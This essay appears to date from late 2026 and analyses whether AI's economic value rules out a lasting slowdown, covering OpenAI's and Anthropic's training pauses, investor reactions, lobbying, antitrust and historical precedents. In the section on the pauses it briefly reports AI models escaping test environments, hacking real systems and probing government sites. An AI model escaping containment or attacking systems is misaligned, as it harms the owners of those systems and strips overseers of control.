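Two calculations from September 2025 did a lot to spread the idea that the American economy depends on AI. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, found that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of US economic growth in the first half of that year, though it made up only about 4% of GDP. Michael Cembalest of JPMorgan found that AI-related shares had provided about 75% of the S&P 500's return since ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Both figures are more than a year old, and Furman's category includes much equipment and software unrelated to AI.

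The 92% also exaggerates what the economy would lose, because many of the chips and computers come from abroad. Statisticians subtract imports from GDP, since Americans did not produce them. Suppose an American company spends $100 million on servers and $75 million of that goes to foreign factories. Investment rises by $100 million, but GDP rises by only $25 million, so cancelling the order would reduce GDP by only $25 million. In *An AI Boom Reversal* (Econbrowser, 2026), the economist Menzie Chinn compares official figures for investment in computers and software with those for imports of computers, parts and chips, and concludes that imports offset a large part of the boom. Chinn's investment figures leave out data centre construction, but adding it for the years with data does not change the overall result.

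Subtracting AI investment from GDP growth also assumes that nothing would replace it. Yglesias (2026) objects in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* that this holds the rest of the economy fixed. Electricians not wiring data centres could work on houses or factories, and other businesses could borrow the money instead. The adjustment would take time, though, and some workers and equipment could be idle in the meantime.

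Share prices may matter more than construction. People tend to spend more when their shares rise, which economists call the wealth effect. In research published by the Banque de France and cited by Chinn, Bigot and Espic (2026) estimate that Americans spend an extra 2.7 cents for each extra dollar of shares they own. On that estimate, rising share prices produced about half of the 2% growth in consumption in 2025.

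### Whether a pullback would cause a recession

Chinn uses a $3 trillion loss of wealth to illustrate what would happen if investment in AI receded and share prices fell with it. If people cut their spending by 2.7 cents for each dollar of wealth lost, they would spend about $81 billion less, or 0.4% of the roughly $22 trillion that American consumers spend in a year. Consumption had grown by 2.5% in the year to September, so Chinn expects growth to slow but stay positive, and describes this as a sort of consensus among forecasters.

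A $3 trillion loss would slow consumption growth by more than 0.4 percentage points, because the economy would also lose the boost from rising share prices. If that boost was worth about one percentage point, as in 2025, consumption would still grow by about 1.1%. A loss of about $12 trillion would bring growth to zero. That is probably less than a fifth of the value of all American shares, which have fallen by more than a fifth several times since 2000. This calculation is crude, because people adjust their spending gradually and the Federal Reserve could cut interest rates in response.

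Some economists think a modest slowdown would do good. Oxford Economics, a forecasting firm, expects that building data centres more slowly would reduce demand for chips, ease inflation and relieve pressure on long-term interest rates. Ed Yardeni, a veteran Wall Street strategist, thinks tighter financing would make the boom last longer by discouraging wasteful projects.

The more worrying forecasts depend on a disorderly fall. Yardeni also warns that share prices could drop further if limits on finance, power or political support tightened, since AI now drives much of the growth in profits and GDP. Chinn accepts that a chaotic adjustment in financial markets would raise uncertainty and reduce spending in ways the wealth effect does not capture, and ends the analysis with "So who knows." Bad news spread between companies on a small scale on 4 December, when CoreWeave's shares fell by 12%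 after the report on OpenAI's revenue. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, fell by 8%, though it was also dealing with a Senate hearing about its chief executive.

These forecasts are about investors losing confidence. A deliberate slowdown in developing new models could have milder effects, because people would keep using the existing models, which need data centres to run. But valuations depend so heavily on growth that investors might react before that became clear.

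### The stake compared with earlier technologies

The table compares each amount with GDP in the year given, because the economy has grown so much that comparing AI with earlier technologies in dollars would be misleading. It uses American GDP, assumed to be about $32 trillion in 2026, for everything except engineered crops.

| Technology and year | Money at stake | Kind of value | Share of GDP |
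|---|---|---|---|
| Prescription drugs, 1962 | $2 billion of annual sales | Realized | 0.3% |
| Supersonic airliners, 1970 | $20 billion of sales by 1990, with a ban over land | Expected | 0.1%, if spread over 20 years |
| Engineered medicines, 1980 | $35 million from Genentech's share sale | Expected | 0.001% |
| Encryption, 1999 | $3.7 billion of approved exports | Mostly realized | 0.04% |
| Engineered crops in the EU, 2011 | €443 million to €929 million a year for farmers | Expected | Less than 0.01% |
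| Frontier AI, 2026 | $108 billion of annual revenue at Anthropic and OpenAI | Realized | 0.3% |
| Data centres and other investment, 2026 | Nearly $800 billion by five companies | Spending in expectation of profit | 2.5% |

The amounts measure different things, so only large differences between them mean much. AI revenue also includes sales outside the United States.

By realized value, frontier AI is about as large as the American drug industry was when Congress tightened the rules on it in 1962. Those rules are still in force, so an industry of this size can be restricted. The investment in AI is much more unusual. It is 2.5% of GDP, which is about seven times the two AI companies' revenue and at least 20 times as large, relative to the economy, as any of the earlier expected gains in the table. American nuclear power might come closer, since dozens of reactors were under construction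 in the mid-1970s. But utilities were already cancelling orders then, whereas the technology companies plan to spend more next year.

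## Political and investor pressure on attempts to slow AI

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, the two best-known makers of frontier AI, slowed some of their own work although no law required it. They did so after AI models from several companies got out of test environments that summer and in some cases hacked real systems. OpenAI paused some training in August and again in September, and Anthropic postponed training its next model from November until at least January. Both companies depend on investors who expect rapid growth, so these slowdowns are a direct test of whether firms with a great deal to lose will hold back despite commercial pressure.

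### What the companies stopped

AI companies build a model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large amount of data. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. A company can pause one stage while continuing others, and it can keep selling its finished models.

In early August, OpenAI paused some tests of an unreleased model, Astra, because of its hacking ability. On 18 August it announced a pause in some training as well, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards, but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime".

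The second pause was broader. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that OpenAI announced on 25 September that it had stopped training its latest models and expected to "hit pause" again as AI developed. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that it restarted on 1 October, six days after the announcement, having tightened security and cut its frontier training off from the internet. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) puts the suspension at 11 days, which would mean that OpenAI had stopped about five days before the announcement.

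Anthropic's delay is the longest of the three. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes the announcement by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei wrote that no security incident had prompted the delay, and that the company wanted a higher standard of security and alignment before it trained the next generation. (Alignment means how well a model follows its users' intentions and human values.)

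| | When | What stopped | Stated reason | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first pause | Announced 18 August | Some training of its latest models | Monitoring, alignment and security had to stay ahead of the risks | Sales, and the launch of GPT-6 Astra by 11 September |
| OpenAI's second pause | Announced 25 September, ended 1 October | Training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models | It needed more safeguards | Sales of released models |
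| Anthropic's delay | November to at least January | Pretraining of its next model | Better security for the model and better alignment | Sales, and the release of Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November |

Anthropic's six-week delay applies to pretraining, although some reports described it as a pause in releasing a model. The company had also pushed back some product launches until it improved the software that detects misuse, Amodei wrote in a passage quoted by Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. It had also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring.

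*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from the teams that build and run its models, to safety and security work indefinitely, and that more than 100 others were to follow. This may matter more than the delay, because those people will still not be building models in February.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much a company gives up by pausing training. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the six weeks on later stages anyway. Another replied that a fake pause, announced so publicly, would probably bring out a whistleblower. It is also unclear how much OpenAI gave up in its pauses. Demand for Astra was so heavy in September that the company was short of computing power, and a company in that position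 gives up less by pausing training if it can use the same chips to serve customers.

### What Amodei meant by pacing

"Pacing" became the companies' word for deliberately slowing gains in model capability without stopping them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, defined it as allowing enough time for companies to align and safeguard their models and for outside evaluators to confirm that they had. He wrote that calls to slow down had made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about the dangers from the weak models of the time. He had changed his mind because AI was helping to build its own successors, which had sped up progress since about the summer, and because the recent incidents suggested to him that a more capable group of badly aligned AI agents could do enormous damage within 6 to 12 months.

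Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives independent evaluators the same sort of access as its employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with their governments' help.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

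Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. The second step is the one that would ease commercial pressure, because a company that slows down with its rivals is less likely to lose customers to them.

Other chief executives quickly supported the essay. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and promised to let in outside evaluators too. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns a rival AI developer, wrote "Dario is right". Berkowitz also notes that Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centres. Altman had raised the idea of a coordinated pause with his staff the same week, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

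These companies lost very little by agreeing in public, and critics suspected they had something to gain. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of arguing for ending open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives encourage a race to the bottom, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Karpf questioned whether the industry should police itself at all.

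These suspicions have some historical support, since costly drug trials and limits on bank branches also protected some of the firms subject to them. A rule that slowed every developer equally could preserve the leader's position. But a desire to protect a lead explains Amodei's proposals for the industry better than it explains a delay Anthropic imposed only on itself.

### How investors and customers reacted

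Anthropic announced the training delay on 30 November, 11 days after its shares began trading. The shares rose about 7% when the market opened that morning, or about $105 billion based on the company's $1.5 trillion value at its offer price.

This is evidence against the idea that investors always punish restraint, but it doesn't prove that they reward it. Nolan notes that people in the industry had shared rumours over the previous weekend of a breakthrough at Anthropic in using AI to defeat encryption, and those rumours alone could have raised the price. Investors may also have taken the delay as a sign that the next model would be very powerful, or thought that waiting six weeks was a small sacrifice to reduce the risk of an accident or a harsh new law.

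A rough calculation suggests that the direct cost was small. Suppose new models produce all of Anthropic's growth, so that starting the next one six weeks late pushes all its later revenue back by six weeks, or 6/13 of a quarter. If revenue multiplies by g each quarter, revenue in any later quarter is lower by

1 − g^(−6/13)

At the third quarter's 47% growth (g = 1.47), the loss is about 16%, or $2.8 billion of the $17 billion the quarter would have brought in. At 10% growth, it is about 4%, or $0.7 billion. Anthropic had more than enough money available to cover either loss.

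The calculation leaves out customers who switch to a rival with a better model, which is probably the larger risk. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Anthropic leads its nearest American rival by three months, a six-week delay would use up about half of that lead. It would also use up between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China. Anthropic may have lost less ground, since OpenAI had also lost time in the autumn.

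In September OpenAI said it would not go public this year while it continued its safety work, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). If safety was the reason, delaying the offering is a larger commercial sacrifice than pausing training for a week or two. But OpenAI was also making heavy losses, so it may have had other reasons to wait.

Customers showed little sign of minding the pauses. In September so many people were using Astra that OpenAI temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan. The company's revenue grew quickly in the quarter when it announced both pauses, and stalled only after the poor reception of GPT-6.2. A weak new model seems to hurt an AI company's business more than a short pause does, which gives the company a reason to keep pauses short.

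Anthropic also faced commercial and social pressure for restraint. Amodei argues that safe practices help the company hire, and that when candidates who turn down other companies explain why, those companies take more interest in the same practices. He calls this a "race to the top". The company's reputation for safety was under strain. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, had resigned in September with a public warning about the dangers of AI. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, he spoke to more than 100 protesters outside its San Francisco headquarters who were calling for a ban on using AI to build more capable AI. If researchers who care about safety are hard to replace, losing them could hurt Anthropic more than a six-week delay would.

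### The White House and the election

AP's reporters listed "pushback from President Donald Trump" among the obstacles to a coordinated slowdown, along with competition and the pursuit of profit. They also wrote that the White House had encouraged the race because it did not want to lose ground to China. This continued Trump's earlier policy. In January 2025 he revoked an order by President Biden requiring developers to report safety tests of their most powerful models, and in December 2025 he told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.

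The administration's position had softened somewhat by late autumn. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) that a White House Accord on Super Intelligence had recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. He also praised the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Neither measure limits how fast a company can train models, so Trump could accept both and still oppose a slowdown.

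Voters also exerted pressure. Johnson writes that a backlash against AI, data centres and Silicon Valley's influence on policy partly defined the November midterm elections. Democrats won the House of Representatives, and their leader there, Hakeem Jeffries, had said in September that regulating AI would be a top priority. Unlike the Australian teenagers who wanted to keep their social media accounts, the people who lost trust in AI were adults who could vote. But many of them also use AI, and they might react differently to a restriction that took away a product they rely on.

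### The antitrust suit

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business. According to the Associated Press, the subscribers alleged that the company leaders' public support for slowing AI amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors.

American antitrust law generally lets a company decide by itself to develop products more slowly, but a company that does so risks losing business to its competitors. An agreement among competitors to slow down together would protect each company's market position, but it may be illegal because customers lose the benefit of competition between them.

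Amodei had already written in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Altman thought safety work did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption. That is true of measures each company can take alone, such as giving outside evaluators access.

The subscribers may find it hard to win, since the Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that similar behaviour by competitors does not support such a claim without facts that suggest an agreement. Even an unsuccessful suit could discourage coordination if it makes the companies' lawyers nervous about meetings on safety. The suit is also an unusual example of buyers acting against a slowdown before they have lost anything. A few subscribers and a lawyer can bring such a suit, so it is weak evidence of what most customers want.

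### Lobbying and election money

AI companies and their investors have spent heavily on politics, mostly to prevent strict rules. Leading the Future, a political fund launched in August 2025, said it had raised $125 million by the end of that year. Its main backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. The fund wants one national framework for AI instead of separate state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state law on frontier AI. By February 2026, Meta planned to spend $65 million on state elections.

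The largest known contribution on the other side also came from an AI company, Anthropic, which in February 2026 gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. At that point, the money for lighter rules totalled $190 million, more than nine times Anthropic's gift. These figures date from before most of the campaign, and they mix money raised with money a company planned to spend.

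Ordinary lobbying costs much less. OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, and Meta, which has many other interests in Washington, spent about $26 million. Kang's estimates for energy policy suggest that spending $3 million only slightly changes one policy's chance of being enacted. The AI companies can easily afford more, since Anthropic brings in $3 million in revenue in less than half an hour at its third-quarter rate.

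Brockman helped to fund the campaign against state laws, but on 30 November he and Altman signed OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The two positions are compatible if OpenAI wants a single federal standard. However, Leading the Future's spending could also defeat politicians who would vote for a strict federal standard.

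The election result suggests that money also has limited political influence. The industry's opponents could draw on public anger that they did not have to spend money to create. Voters chose a House majority that has promised more regulation than the one it replaces.

### Proposals to make slowing compulsory

In his November essay, Amodei asked Congress for a law covering every frontier developer. It would require companies to assess the risks of internal training runs as well as finished products. It would also require outside testing, audits and embedded evaluators.

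Two further parts of the proposal would directly slow development. One is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors. A company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help develop the next one. Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day version, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

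A 90-day wait could slow AI development much more than a 14-day wait. A company might finish a new frontier model every six months and immediately use it to help develop the next. If no useful work could happen during the wait, 14 days would lengthen the six-month cycle by about 8%, and 90 days by about half. The actual delays would be shorter because researchers could keep working with the older model.

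The other part is pacing, and Johnson reports that Amodei described two ways to do it. The government could limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, or it could stop them from training and releasing new models until they had adequate safeguards. Amodei prefers the second because it rewards companies for making their models safe. A federal centre for AI standards could decide when a pause was needed, but Congress would have to give it that power.

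Congress had passed no such law when Amodei wrote. An earlier bill, introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in September 2025, would have barred companies from deploying advanced AI systems unless they took part in a federal testing programme, and fined violators at least $1 million a day. Bills that have not passed when a new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, and supporters will have to reintroduce them. Trump could veto any bill Congress passes.

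California regulates frontier AI but does not require developers to slow down. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their largest models and to hold back any that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. OpenAI opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes, then said that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about 0.0015% of Anthropic's annual revenue.

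The dispute over state laws is therefore also about how fast AI develops. Amodei wants a federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026), otherwise a critic of Anthropic's strategy, agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. If Congress instead blocked state laws and passed a weak federal one, the law would require less of companies than it does now. Amodei also supports three bills on chips and the machines that make them. These are meant to hold back China and would not slow American developers.

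### Whether restraint was cheap or merely brief

The events of 2026 can support the view that restraint does little commercial harm. OpenAI stopped training twice during a quarter of rapid growth. Anthropic announced its delay just after its record share offering, and its share price rose. These events don't refute Barnett and colleagues' argument, which is compatible with delays, but people who expected competition to make even a short unilateral pause impossible were wrong.

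The pauses could equally be evidence of how little the companies will give up. OpenAI's second pause ended within two weeks, and Anthropic's was due to last about six weeks. The recombinant DNA pause of 1974 lasted seven months, and almost none of the scientists who followed it had products to sell. Both AI companies have ruled out going much further. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", and OpenAI considers it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Mowshowitz judges from Anthropic's record that it sometimes makes a short-term sacrifice for safety and sometimes does not.

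The companies paused work on future models, whose value was still only expected, and mostly left alone the products people were already paying for. Anthropic's delayed launches are a partial exception. This pattern fits the histories of Uber and SOPA, and it means the pauses put very little current revenue at risk.

However, most of Anthropic's valuation came from expected profits, so a serious threat to its next model should have worried shareholders. The rise in its shares suggests they did not see the delay as a serious threat. They probably assumed that it would be short, or that rivals would lose time too. Anthropic has said it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. An extension while OpenAI was releasing a stronger model would be a much harder test, because Anthropic would lose customers for as long as it waited.

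## Whether AI's commercial value rules out a lasting slowdown

Even if Anthropic extends its delay past January, a pause of a few months would be a long way from a slowdown that still binds after ten years. The case that commercial value makes a lasting slowdown implausible goes roughly like this:

1. Companies could capture an exceptionally large amount of value from frontier AI.
2. Restrictions on technologies with that much capturable value have usually given way.
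3. AI does not differ from those technologies in any way that would help a restriction last.
4. A lasting slowdown of frontier AI is therefore implausible.

Barnett and colleagues argue for a similar but narrower conclusion. They accept that governments may be able to delay or regulate a technology like AI, and deny only that anyone can forgo it entirely. Two years earlier, Barnett's *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023) gave a 10% to 50% chance that legal restrictions with no fixed end date would delay advanced AI by more than ten years. By advanced AI he meant systems that could cheaply do nearly all human intellectual work. A restriction has to bind for about ten years to cause a delay that long, so Barnett, a prominent believer in technological inevitability, thought a lasting slowdown quite possible. He may have changed his mind since.

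### How large the value is

The money at stake is large, but most of it is expected rather than already earned. Five technology companies are investing about seven times as much this year as Anthropic and OpenAI take in, and forecasts are much higher. Karpf notes that Anthropic has claimed a total addressable market of $30 trillion, nearly the annual output of the American economy. That figure is the revenue available if AI won every sale it could compete for.

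A huge market doesn't guarantee AI companies huge profits. Several companies sell similar models and prices have been falling quickly, so customers may get most of the benefit, as they did with the innovations Nordhaus studied. But people lobby based on what they expect to earn, and investors expect to earn a lot. So the claim about AI's value is mostly right for now, though it depends on forecasts that could change within months.

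### Whether such restrictions usually give way

The historical claim, that restrictions on commercially valuable technologies don't last, is much weaker. US officials dropped most of the recombinant DNA rules within eight years, and relaxed the export controls on encryption about five years after online shopping began. But the 1962 drug law, Europe's limits on engineered crops, the ban on paying for kidneys and China's blocks on foreign websites have all lasted well over ten years, although each affected a market that was very valuable to somebody. Nobody knows how often such restrictions fail.

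The known cases probably leave out many restrictions that worked. Maas argues that people notice dangerous new weapons and failed arms treaties, while a technology that nobody built may be mentioned only in an obscure footnote. For example, governments pursued or considered roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The argument is a fair correction to the idea that restraint never works, but it is less useful as evidence about commercial value because many of Maas's examples are military projects without paying customers.

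Barnett and colleagues' examples of failure have a different weakness, which is that they all involve governments trying to stop an existing technology from spreading. The examples are Catholic monarchies' attempts to control the printing press, Britain's nineteenth-century ban on exporting industrial machinery, and American limits on encryption. Heninger argued in his essay for AI Impacts that preventing an invention is much easier than stopping people from copying one. Inventing usually takes a rare combination of skilled people, money and institutions, often gathered in one or two cities, and when regulation destroys such a cluster, it rarely reappears abroad. He notes that Russia and China approved Covid vaccines before Western countries did, but that their vaccines were less effective.

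A limit on building stronger AI models would be a restriction on invention, so by Heninger's argument it would be more likely to last. If the leading companies stopped, their followers would have less to copy. But Chinese developers are not far behind and have skilled researchers, so they might not need to copy anyone.

### What makes AI harder or easier to restrict

If the forecasts are right, AI would give its adopters a much bigger advantage than engineered maize or a faster airliner. Barnett and colleagues reason that machines could in principle do any task, so a country that refused to adopt AI would quickly fall far behind. In his earlier essay, Barnett compared the problem to tax havens. Governments have a strong shared interest in taxing capital, yet havens survive because each gains so much by undercutting the rest. A country that broke an agreement on AI might gain far more, and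 could become richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade.

Maas is more hopeful about restraint in general but also expects it to be harder with AI. In the past, technologies were easier to give up when they needed long development with no profitable uses along the way, when a single institution controlled them, or when the public disliked them. AI companies have had products to sell at every stage, and several compete. Public dislike of AI has probably grown since Maas wrote in 2022, judging by the backlash during the midterm elections.

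Other features make AI easier to restrict. Heninger points out that, at several stages of the supply chain, only one or a few companies in the world can do the most advanced work. Training a leading model also takes so much computing power that governments could track it.

Barnett doubts that control over hardware would work for long. Suppose an international ban raised the cost of computing hardware by 1,000%, or eleven times. The price of computing has historically halved every two to three years, and it takes about 3.5 halvings to undo an elevenfold increase. Better algorithms also reduce the amount of computing a model needs. In computer vision, one estimate found that the amount halved every nine months. If the price halves every *h* years and the computing needed halves every *a* years, the time until training costs are back where they started is

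3.5 ÷ (1/*h* + 1/*a*) years.

| Price of computing halves every | Computing needed halves every | Time until the ban's effect on cost disappears |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 years | Never | 9 years |
| 2.5 years | 9 months | 2 years |
| 2.5 years | 5 years | 6 years |
| 10 years | 10 years | 17 years |

The top two rows use the historical rates Barnett cited. The bottom two use invented rates to show what might happen if the ban slowed progress itself. Heninger expects algorithmic progress to slow dramatically under a long pause, as money and talent move to other industries. This is plausible, since few people would pay for research they could not use. But AI can now do some of the research. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that the pace of AI research at Anthropic had doubled by October, mostly because of automation (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’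 might be the key*). METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from a 30% speed-up to a tripling. Anyone who secretly kept a strong model running during a ban might therefore need far fewer researchers.

Barnett concluded that a pause lasting more than a few decades would probably require a world government with very intrusive surveillance. Heninger thinks this is a kind of mistake people have made before. After 1978, the United States did not build another nuclear plant for 45 years because ordinary regulators made reactors too expensive, and the rest of the economy kept growing. Someone who learned in 1978 that no plants would be built for that long might have predicted a war, an economic collapse or a police state.

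Heninger and Barnett disagree less than this suggests. According to Heninger, Barnett has argued that existing institutions might manage a 50-year pause by gradually tightening their rules, but that a 1,000-year pause would need something more dramatic. Heninger says most of his historical evidence is about pauses of around 50 years.

Heninger's comparison with nuclear power is weakest on commercial value, because the United States could burn gas instead of building reactors, but nothing else does what advanced AI might do. In 2023, Heninger could also say that officials had no way to tell AI's economic promises from the hype around other technologies. They now have better evidence, including AI companies' revenue and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, that an unreleased Anthropic model produced in November.

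### Rivalry with China

In his November essay, Amodei wrote that he opposes stopping or pausing AI because he believes that authoritarian states must not build it first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. None of these reasons is about profit, though a chief executive about to report to new shareholders might also have commercial reasons.

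The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The United States would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume work as slowly as they could without losing their lead. The group thinks that making the risks very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead would allow.

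Amodei hopes for a much shorter delay. In September he wrote that even an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk. But he puts the lead over China at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. On these figures, a delay of a year or two would use up the whole lead unless China also slowed down or American chip export controls held China back. Competition with China is therefore an obstacle to both his proposal and the AI Futures Project's, and it would remain even if AI companies earned nothing and governments wanted AI only for their armies.

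The obstacle may not be permanent. The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objects that Barnett and colleagues ignore the possibility that humanity will get better at acting together. That possibility matters over decades, but the survival of tax havens is a reason not to expect such improvement soon.

### Restricting new models without restricting sales

Limiting the development of stronger models, unlike banning AI sales, would let more than a billion people keep using a familiar product. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* describes a 2023 debate in which even people who disagreed about pausing AI agreed to some extent on this distinction. A successful pause would ban new frontier models, such as those trained with more computing power than OpenAI's GPT-4, while smaller models and new uses would either continue freely or go through a regulator like the FDA.

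A restriction on developing new models should be easier to keep in place than one on existing models, because users would not miss a model that did not exist. Wikipedia's readers and Uber's passengers defended services they already used. Hardly anyone campaigned for the medicines that American drug companies never developed after 1962. Anthropic could go on earning revenue from its existing models, though it would lose expected growth.

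Much depends on that growth, including most of Anthropic's market value and its ability to meet its spending commitments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's prospectus to mean that its core business plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. He also concludes from the document that Anthropic will let outside evaluators in but will not otherwise slow down unless the whole industry does.

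A rule that covered every company would remove the fear of falling behind, but it could also reduce the leaders' profits. If the rule capped how capable models could be, weaker companies would eventually reach the cap and sell much the same product. Prices would fall towards the cost of running the models, and customers would get most of the benefit. The leading companies would probably prefer a limit on how fast models improve, since this could preserve their lead.

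Limits that cost companies little may also achieve little. The AI Futures Project used a model of AI progress to estimate how much time several measures would gain:

- Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. The group thinks this is a slight underestimate.
- A 14-day wait before using each improved model for AI research, kept up as progress accelerates, would put off the full automation of that research by about two weeks.
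- A wait of 60 to 90 days would put it off by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

These are the middle values of very wide ranges, but they suggest that a slowdown of several years would have to restrict research itself, which is what investors are paying for. The companies' tolerance of a pretraining delay is therefore weak evidence that they would accept a limit strong enough to cause such a slowdown.

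Any such limit must also apply to something measurable. The AI Futures Project favours caps on the computing power companies use for research. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested coordinating by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Kahn notes that nobody has yet found a good way to get the industry to agree to a slowdown or to enforce one.

### What could weaken the companies' resistance

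A fall in the stock market would leave AI companies with less money for research and lobbying, and might make them want a slowdown. In *AI slowdown calls expose the financial strain of the frontier race*, Hsiao (2026) observes that coordination could ease the financial pressure on companies, because each has to pay for both the next round of research and the data centres that serve its customers. Hsiao found no public evidence that this was the reason for the companies' appeals in September. In *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, Albergotti (2026) suggests that spending billions on a race to build the most capable model may not be the best sales pitch.

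But a crash would also slow AI even without legal restrictions, and a government worried about a recession might hesitate to restrict the industry further. If officials did act, the restriction might face little opposition mainly because it held little back, like NIH's pause on new stem-cell lines in 2026. Only the return of investors would test whether the restriction could last.

Companies may also support a rule that protects them. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, accepts that the calls for pacing may be sincere but thinks extra time would also be strategically useful to the leading AI companies. Small American banks preserved limits on bank branches for decades for similar reasons. AI companies would have to give up more than those banks did, because a real slowdown would limit their own products as well as their competitors'. They are most likely to defend the parts of a slowdown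 that mainly burden others, such as tests that a new company could not afford.

Third, a slowdown could last despite AI's commercial value if the technology's owners come to fear it. In most earlier cases the people who stood to profit were not the ones in danger, but with AI they might be. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that its CEO, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 25%.

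Fear of this kind gives owners a stronger reason to accept a rule that binds every company than to stop alone. Suppose the risk is 10%, and would fall only to 9% if one company stopped, because its rivals would carry on. That company's owners would give up their whole business to reduce the risk by one percentage point. If a law stopped every company and cut the risk to 2%, each company's owners would still give up their business, but the risk would fall by eight points.

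Smaller disasters give owners less reason for caution. Anthropic warned that a catastrophic accident could cause more harm than any single insurer, and perhaps the whole insurance industry, could cover. A company can't pay out more than it has, so its owners lose no more money from a trillion-dollar disaster than from one just large enough to bankrupt it. Mowshowitz says legal liability is vital but not enough on its own, because the incentives are misaligned.

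Anthropic's managers have unusual freedom to act on such fears. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), a company owned by the founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and trustees with no financial interest can choose a majority of the board. The law also requires Anthropic to balance shareholders' profits against a stated public benefit. Ordinary shareholders therefore can't vote to make the company speed up, but they can sell their shares, and lenders, customers and employees can go elsewhere.

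### Weeks, years and decades

AI's commercial value does not prevent slowdowns of a few weeks, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both voluntarily slowed down for that long. It does make voluntary slowdowns of a year or more unlikely, because a company acting alone would lose customers to its rivals long before then.

A legal slowdown of a few years is more plausible. *Deconfusing Pauses* distinguishes slowing AI, which countries can do with ordinary regulations and economic measures, from a long moratorium, which would need unprecedented international cooperation. The United States could slow its own companies for some months while keeping its lead. After that, it would need China to slow down too, or have to accept falling behind. AI's large revenue would make such a law hard to pass, but Congress tightened the rules on medicines in 1962, when the drug industry was about as large relative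 to the economy.

Whether an AI slowdown could last ten years or more depends largely on how strict it is. American drug companies have grown enormously under 64-year-old rules that still delay their products. A regulator that approved each new AI model only after long testing could last in the same way, with companies earning more every year even though their models arrived later. AI's commercial value does not make this implausible, although China's progress could still persuade Congress to loosen the rules.

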